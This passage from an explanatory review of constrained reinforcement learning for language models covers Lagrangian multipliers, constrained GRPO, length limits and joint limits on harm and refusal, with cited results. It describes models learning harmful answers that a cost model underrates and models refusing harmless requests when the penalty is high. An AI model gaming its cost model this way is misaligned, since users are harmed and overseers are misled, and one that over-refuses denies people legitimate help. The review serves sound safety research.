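where π₀ is the original model, R₁ and R₂ are the expected rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the targets. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can be positive or negative. If a reward is below its target, the multiplier moves up and training pushes the reward higher. If the reward overshoots, the multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

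This method reached higher final quality than PPO with fixed weights. Each method had ten preliminary runs, used to choose the weights for PPO and to find the targets for the constrained method, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The constrained method also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Results were worse when the targets were 10% higher or lower, or when they were found by considering each reward separately, so the benefit depends on finding the proxy points fairly accurately.

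To avoid the ten preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried moving the targets during training with the Nelder–Mead method. For two rewards, the method keeps three candidate pairs of targets, which form a triangle, and repeatedly replaces the worst pair with a more promising one. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and still gave good results. But the range of achievable targets was small, so the first triangle had a fair chance of already containing a good pair.

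The experiments used automatic measures instead of human judges throughout, so they don't show how well the method tracks real human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method as a baseline, with one learned reward model instead of several rule-based rewards. This is a useful extension but doesn't repeat the original experiment.

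### Constrained versions of GRPO

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A limit can be added by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward before this calculation, but the division can then cancel the multiplier. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows this for prompts where the reward is 1 − p, with p the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. Suppose two answers have p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. At λ = 0, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and their advantages are 1 and −1. At λ = 4, the penalised rewards are 0 and −2, but the advantages are still 1 and −1. Raising the multiplier therefore doesn't change the update. In Han's experiments, the multiplier rose to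 between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than with no limit.

Rewards that measure something other than harm don't cancel the multiplier completely, but they distort it. Girgis and colleagues prove that raising the multiplier on one cost also changes the relative influence of the reward and of the other costs. Their remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately and only then combine them:

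A = λ_r Z_r − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂ − …

Each Z is a standardised reward or cost, and the weights add up to 1. Each cost is 1 if an answer violates the corresponding requirement and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state every limit as a percentage of answers.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints concerned correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the average length in tokens.

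| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, weights set by hand | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

Standardising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every size. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its answers to 127 tokens and got nearly a quarter of them wrong. With the correctness constraint properly enforced, it used twice as many tokens but got only about a ninth wrong. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better at this size but needed a value network, and it did much worse with the two smaller models.

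Han's experiments independently support the central claim that a multiplier has little effect if the algorithm combines reward and cost first. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to language-model agents that make clinical decisions. Its algorithm also blocks actions that are invalid in the current state, so the multipliers don't have to discourage them.

### Limits on answer length

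Models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to. The usual remedy is a length penalty. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many versions, including some that penalize long answers less heavily. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit in tokens instead of choosing a penalty.

*LACONIC* (2026) sets a limit B on the average length and gives an answer of length L the cost

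(L − B) / B.

With B = 1,000, a 1,500-token answer has a cost of 0.5 and a 600-token answer has a cost of −0.4. A limit on the average works well here because short answers to simple arithmetic leave room for the longer answers that olympiad problems need. The method also doesn't need a learned judge, because a computer can count tokens exactly.

*Leash* (2025) describes a similar method that penalises only excess length. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut the number of tokens by about 60% on average while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Training also converged faster than with a constant penalty. The developer can instead fix the required accuracy and minimise length, as in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025). This works better when the developer knows how accurate the model must be but not how many tokens that takes.

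### Why harmful text is harder to limit than collisions

Harm in text is a matter of judgement, unlike collisions, which a simulator can count. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or harmful. If it had the same error rate on the final model's answers, it would misjudge about 150 in 1,000, although people found only about 25 in 1,000 harmful. The language model can also learn to give more of any kind of harmful answer that the cost model underrates, just as the taxi's collisions moved to the rear bumper, where it had no sensor.

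As with crowded rooms, an average over prompts can hide rare failures. A model that helps with every request for a weapon can still meet a 2% limit on violations if such requests make up 1% of prompts. People who want harmful answers also deliberately choose prompts on which the model fails, whereas a robot meets crowded rooms by chance. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that, to make training feasible, many methods, such as Safe RLHF, limit the expected cost instead of the cost of each answer.

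Another difficulty is that GRPO learns nothing from such a prompt if every sampled answer is equally harmful, because none of them is better than the group's average. Raising λ doesn't change this.

Refusing is also an easy way to meet a limit on harm. If λ is high, a model may refuse anything that looks risky, just as the taxi parks when its fine is too high. The model may then refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

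### Limits on harm and refusal together

Han's experiments used two 10% limits, one on the share of harmful requests that the model helps with and one on the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Each limit had its own multiplier. The model, Qwen3-VL-2B, takes both images and text, so part of a harmful request can be hidden in a picture.

A frozen 4-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal. It ranked answers well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, which turned out to matter more. A multiplier settles when the measured rate equals the limit. If the measured rate is the true rate plus a bias b, the true rate settles at

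limit − b.

Because the judge overstated refusals by 16 points, the model could meet the 10% limit only by refusing −6% of harmless requests, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, although the model refused only about 2%, and the resulting pressure against refusing worked against the limit on harm. A bias in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the judge understates harm by 5 points, a limit of 10% permits a true rate of 15%.

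Han corrected the estimates with a curve fitted to labelled answers from the training prompts. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to around one percentage point. A separate, larger model then judged the trained models' answers to 1,037 requests designed to elicit harmful answers and 100 harmless ones that look risky. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
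|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained GRPO, uncorrected estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction accounts for most of the reduction in harm. Refusals rose, but the 4% figure is only four requests out of 100, and the model refused at most 2% of a broader set of 400 harmless requests.

The 10% limit doesn't predict any of these figures. Even the model trained without limits was below 10% on the test requests, because Han had picked harder requests for training, ones that the original model sometimes answered harmfully and sometimes didn't. The constrained model exceeded 10% on HADES, a set of attacks that hide the intent in specially optimised images. It gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the model trained without limits. An operator who wants at most 10% harmful answers in use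 would therefore need to test the model on requests like those it will receive, and attackers may still find harmful requests that the tests didn't cover.

Another run held λ at 2, close to where the adjusted multiplier ended, and 9.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.1% when λ changed during training. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' result, but with only one run of each, the difference could be due to chance.

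*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images. It reports that the ordinary multiplier update could make such a model collapse, so it caps λ. The cap protects the model's general ability to answer, but if λ reaches the cap, the penalty may be too low to enforce the safety limit.

### Stronger guarantees

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. The paper's method uses the approach of Thomas and colleagues described earlier, in which a model must pass a statistical test before the algorithm returns it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, so an operator can use the method without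 retraining the model.

Theorists have begun to extend convergence proofs developed for robots to learning from human feedback. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that learn from comparisons without fitting a reward model and proves that they converge to the best policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several constraints at once and addresses the problem that the average of the policies produced during training can be safe while the final policy isn't.

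A still stricter requirement is that every model run during training must also meet the limits, including the slightly altered copies that some algorithms use to collect feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes this requirement and a method that meets it with high probability. For language models, the requirement matters mainly when the feedback comes from real users. A harmful answer does no damage if it goes only to a scoring program, so developers can tolerate violations in training that would be unacceptable on a physical robot.

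The results above come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they don't show whether any company has trained a publicly released model with an adjusted penalty on harm. Meta did release Llama 2, but according to Dai and colleagues, its developers used separate models for different qualities and had to adjust the weight given to each one by hand.
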